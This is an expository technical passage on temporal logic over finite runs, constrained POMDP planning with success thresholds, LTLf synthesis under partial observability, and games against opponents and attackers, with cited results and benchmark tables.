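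### The same formulas on a run that ends

Let σ₀ … σₙ be the labels along a finite run. F φ is true at step i if φ is true at some step from i to n, and G φ is true if φ is true at all of those steps. φ U ψ requires ψ to be true by step n. X φ requires a next step to exist, so it is false at step n whatever φ is. As a result, ¬X φ and X ¬φ are no longer equivalent. Some versions of LTLf add a "weak next" operator that is always true at the last step.

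The formula G F a changes the most on finite runs. It requires F a at every step, including the last. No steps follow the last one, so a must be true there, which also makes F a true at every earlier step. G F a therefore means only that a is true at the last step, and F G a means the same. The response goal G(a → F b) keeps its usual meaning.

Suppose that a run in the two-room world ends when the agent chooses "stop", and that its last state is the one the agent stopped in. The table compares the best probabilities with those for infinite runs:

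| Formula | Infinite runs | Finite runs |
|---|---|---|
| G F a | 1, by always going on | 1/2, by stopping in any room |
| F G a | 0, since the agent cannot stay in A | 1/2, by stopping in any room |
| F a | 1, by always going on | as close to 1 as desired, but never 1 |
| G(a → F b) | 1 | 1, by stopping in the hall |

On finite runs, G F a becomes the earlier goal "stop directly from A", and F a becomes "enter A at least once, and then stop".

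### Why a task that ends becomes reachability

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) can replace the parity automaton. It has accepting states instead of priorities and accepts a run if it is in one of them after the last label. For G F a, the states "A now" and "not A" are still enough, and "A now" is accepting.

The translation is also simpler, because making a nondeterministic automaton deterministic only requires tracking the set of states it could be in and checking whether the final set contains an accepting state. The size of the DFA can still be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

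To succeed, the agent must end the run while the automaton is in an accepting state. We can model this by adding a "finish" action to the product, which leads to a success state from accepting pairs and to a failure state from all others. Every LTLf goal then becomes a reachability goal. By the earlier results for POMDPs, an algorithm can decide almost-sure success for every LTLf formula, whereas no algorithm can do this for every LTL formula. The limit-sure and quantitative problems remain undecidable if there is no limit on the number of steps. If the number of steps is fixed, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so an algorithm could in principle try them all.

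### Reward with a minimum probability of success

A designer may want a robot to earn as much reward as possible while still completing its task most of the time. Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, state this as a constrained problem:

maximise E[Σₜ rₜ] subject to Pr(φ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where φ is an LTLf formula and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. The run must have a finite expected length. It may last a fixed number of steps, end with a fixed probability at each step, or end when the agent reaches a goal state.

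The method combines the POMDP with a DFA for φ and pays an extra reward of 1 if the run ends in an accepting state. The expected value of this extra reward is Pr(φ). A multiplier λ then turns the constraint into part of the objective:

E[Σₜ rₜ] + λ · (Pr(φ) − (1 − δ)).

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary POMDP problem, which the SARSOP program can solve approximately. The method then estimates Pr(φ) by simulation, raising λ to make success more valuable if the estimate is below 1 − δ and lowering λ otherwise. After K rounds it has K policies, and the final policy picks one at random before the run starts and follows it throughout.

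Mixing policies helps meet the threshold exactly. For example, if a careful policy succeeds with probability 0.9 and a more rewarding one with probability 0.5, choosing the careful one three times out of four gives an average of 0.8. But a robot that draws the second policy follows it for the entire run and has a 50% chance of failing. In one experiment, Kalagarla and colleagues saw the agent occasionally ignore the constraint and maximise its reward.

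They tested the method on small grids. In the first two tasks below, the robot sometimes ends up on the wrong square, and its position readings are often off by one square.

| Task | Required probability | Achieved probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a and never enter b | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Reach a or b; after any visit to b, reach c before d | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Reach a and avoid an obstacle in an unknown corner | 0.85 | 0.81 | 2.73 |
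| Visit a and b in an order the robot has to discover | 0.90 | 0.87 | −14 |
| Two robots with ordered visits and no collisions | 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.59 |

Three of the five policies fell short of the threshold, by up to 0.04, so a designer who needs a firm minimum should set the threshold slightly higher. In the obstacle task, the obstacle can be in either of two corners. One corner offers more reward, but the robot's sensor detects the obstacle much better in the other. The robot usually passes near the corner where detection is easier, visits a, and then goes to the higher-reward corner if the obstacle isn't there.

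In further tests on the second task, the reward fell as the required probability of success rose. It was about 1.31 at a probability of 0.5, 1.12 at 0.7 and 0.94 at 0.9.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. If λ cannot exceed B and the solver is exact, the loss of reward is at most 2B√(2 ln 3 / K). For B = 5 and the 100 rounds used in these further tests, this bound is about 1.5, which is more than the whole reward. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 22,000 rounds.

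### Sure winning

So far, everything outside the agent's control has been random. The quadrotor with the precise camera relied on this randomness when it waited in a corner for the ground agent to move to one side. A hostile ground agent could stay diagonally opposite the corner forever, leaving the quadrotor with no safe way out.

A policy is sure winning, or achieves sure success, if every run consistent with it satisfies the goal. A run is consistent with a policy if the policy might choose each action in the run and each transition is possible.

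Synthesis is the task of building such a policy from a formula. The agent sets some of the propositions, called outputs, and the environment sets the rest, called inputs. For LTLf formulas with visible inputs, *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2015) reduces the problem to a reachability game on the DFA. Let W₀ be the set of accepting states. Wᵢ₊₁ consists of Wᵢ and every state from which some setting of the outputs leads into Wᵢ whatever the inputs are. The sets stop growing after at most as many rounds as the DFA has states, and the agent can win if and only if the starting state is in the final set.

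### Synthesis when some inputs are hidden

*LTLf and LDLf Synthesis Under Partial Observability* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2016) extends the problem to hidden inputs. The agent must choose its outputs and decide when to stop using only the visible inputs. When it stops, the formula must be true for every possible sequence of hidden inputs.

Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability*, illustrate the difference with the formula

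(G F u → F(i ↔ o)) ∧ (G F ¬u → F(i ∨ o)),

where u and i are inputs, o is the output, and ↔ means that both sides have the same value. On a finite run, G F u means that u is true at the last step. The agent sees the current visible inputs before it sets o. If it can see u, it always finishes in one step, by copying i to o if u is true and making o true if u is false.

If u is hidden, the agent has to satisfy both F(i ↔ o) and F(i ∨ o) before it can safely stop. If i is true at the first step, setting o to true satisfies both. If i is false, no value of o satisfies both at that step, so the agent sets o to true at the first step and copies i to o at the second.

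The standard method is a subset construction, which tracks the set of automaton states that the hidden inputs could have led to. This set is like a belief support, but over automaton states. The agent may stop only when every state in the set is accepting. These sets form a new game with nothing hidden, so the method for visible inputs can solve it.

Because there can be exponentially many sets, deciding whether the agent can win on a given DFA is EXPTIME-complete with hidden inputs, but takes only linear time without them. When the goal is given as a formula, this method takes triply exponential time (3EXPTIME), because building the DFA already takes doubly exponential time.

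De Giacomo and Vardi avoid the third exponential with a different construction. They start from a nondeterministic automaton for the negated formula and delete the hidden inputs from its transitions, so that it guesses them. They then make this automaton deterministic and swap its accepting and non-accepting states. The resulting DFA accepts a visible sequence exactly when no hidden inputs could violate the formula. Synthesis from a formula is therefore 2EXPTIME-complete, the same class as with full observation.

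Tabajara and Vardi (2020), in *LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability*, implemented both algorithms and found that the 3EXPTIME one was often faster, despite its worse theoretical bound. They also tried a translation into monadic second-order logic, in which formulas can quantify over sets of steps. A hidden input corresponds to the set of steps at which it is true, so the formula can include "for all hidden inputs", and an existing program converts the formula into a DFA. This approach performed best overall.

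### Building the game only where it is needed

All of these programs built the entire automaton before looking for a winning policy. In April 2026, Alon and colleagues published a method that does both at once. After each step, it computes what remains to be satisfied for every possible value of the hidden inputs, and joins these requirements with "and". The resulting formula represents a set of automaton states. The method merges formulas that are equivalent in propositional logic, which keeps their number at most doubly exponential. It can stop as soon as it finds a winning policy, without exploring the rest of the game.

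The researchers added the method to the Spot library and compared it with the subset and second-order programs of Tabajara and Vardi, with a limit of 90 seconds per problem. They also tested a version that builds the entire automaton first. The table shows how many times faster the new method was:

| Problem family | Problems | Compared with the better older program | Compared with building the automaton first |
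|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 8 | 127 | 16.5 |
| Moving target | 9 | 28 | 1.2 |
| Private peek | 1,600 | 126 | 1.2 |
| Chomp | 22 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Single counter | 20 | 7,893 | 4.5 |
| Double counter | 20 | 916 | 5.1 |
| Nim | 88 | 32 | 4.6 |

For most families, the gain came mainly from the new way of constructing the automaton, but for Chomp, almost all of it came from solving the game during the construction. The first three families were designed with hidden inputs. The other four come from a synthesis competition with full observation, and the researchers hid a random half of the inputs, so these four may not resemble problems that designers face.

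### How much the opponent can see

Suppose that in each round the agent chooses one of two doors, and the opponent then locks one. The agent wants to get through at least once. If the opponent can see the agent's choice, it can lock that door every time. If it can't, an agent that chooses at random each round will eventually get through with probability 1, but it still has no sure-winning policy, because the opponent might guess correctly forever.

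The opponent's knowledge can therefore decide whether almost-sure winning is possible. It makes no difference to sure winning, since an opponent that sees nothing might still happen to make the worst possible moves. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Majumdar (2012), in *Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games*, collect the complexity results for games that combine chance with an opponent:

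| Kind of success | Condition | Opponent sees everything | Opponent sees only part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | any parity condition | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Almost-sure | safety | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Almost-sure | reachability, Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Almost-sure | coBüchi, parity in general | undecidable | undecidable |

Planning against an opponent that sees less can be harder, even though the opponent is weaker, because a good policy may have to exploit what the opponent doesn't know. When the opponent sees everything, the decidable problems are in the same complexity classes as for a POMDP without an opponent.

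The paper concerns a controller whose sensors report the entire state but sometimes get parts of it wrong, while the opponent sees the true state. If the opponent also sees the faulty reports, it knows everything the controller knows, and the problem reduces to a game in which the opponent sees everything. Otherwise, the problem reduces to a game in which both sides have partial information.

### Defending a system against an attacker

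Ramasubramanian, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Control under Partial Observability with Temporal Logic Constraints*, study a defender that has to satisfy an LTL formula on infinite runs while an attacker tries to prevent it. Both have imperfect sensors, they act at the same time, and chance also affects the outcome. The goal is to find the defender policy with the highest probability of success against the worst attacker:

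max over defenders, min over attackers, of Pr(φ).

Both sides use finite-state controllers. As with a single controller, this gives a finite Markov chain, and the defender succeeds if the chain reaches a recurrent class that satisfies the goal.

The algorithm looks for controllers that make a suitable recurrent class possible. It starts with all moves allowed and removes any defender action that could lead to a bad state under some attacker action. Every pair of controllers it returns has such a class, but it can miss solutions because it considers only the latest observations.

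In the paper's example, the defender moves on a grid of six squares and has to visit a goal square infinitely often without ever entering an unsafe one. A move goes as intended with probability 0.8, or 0.6 under attack. The example shows which actions the algorithm removes but doesn't include a probability of success.

The method also assumes that the defender knows how many memory states the attacker has. In the example, the attacker has only one, so it can't count steps or wait until a planned time to attack. A policy that is optimal against this attacker could do much worse against one with more memory.
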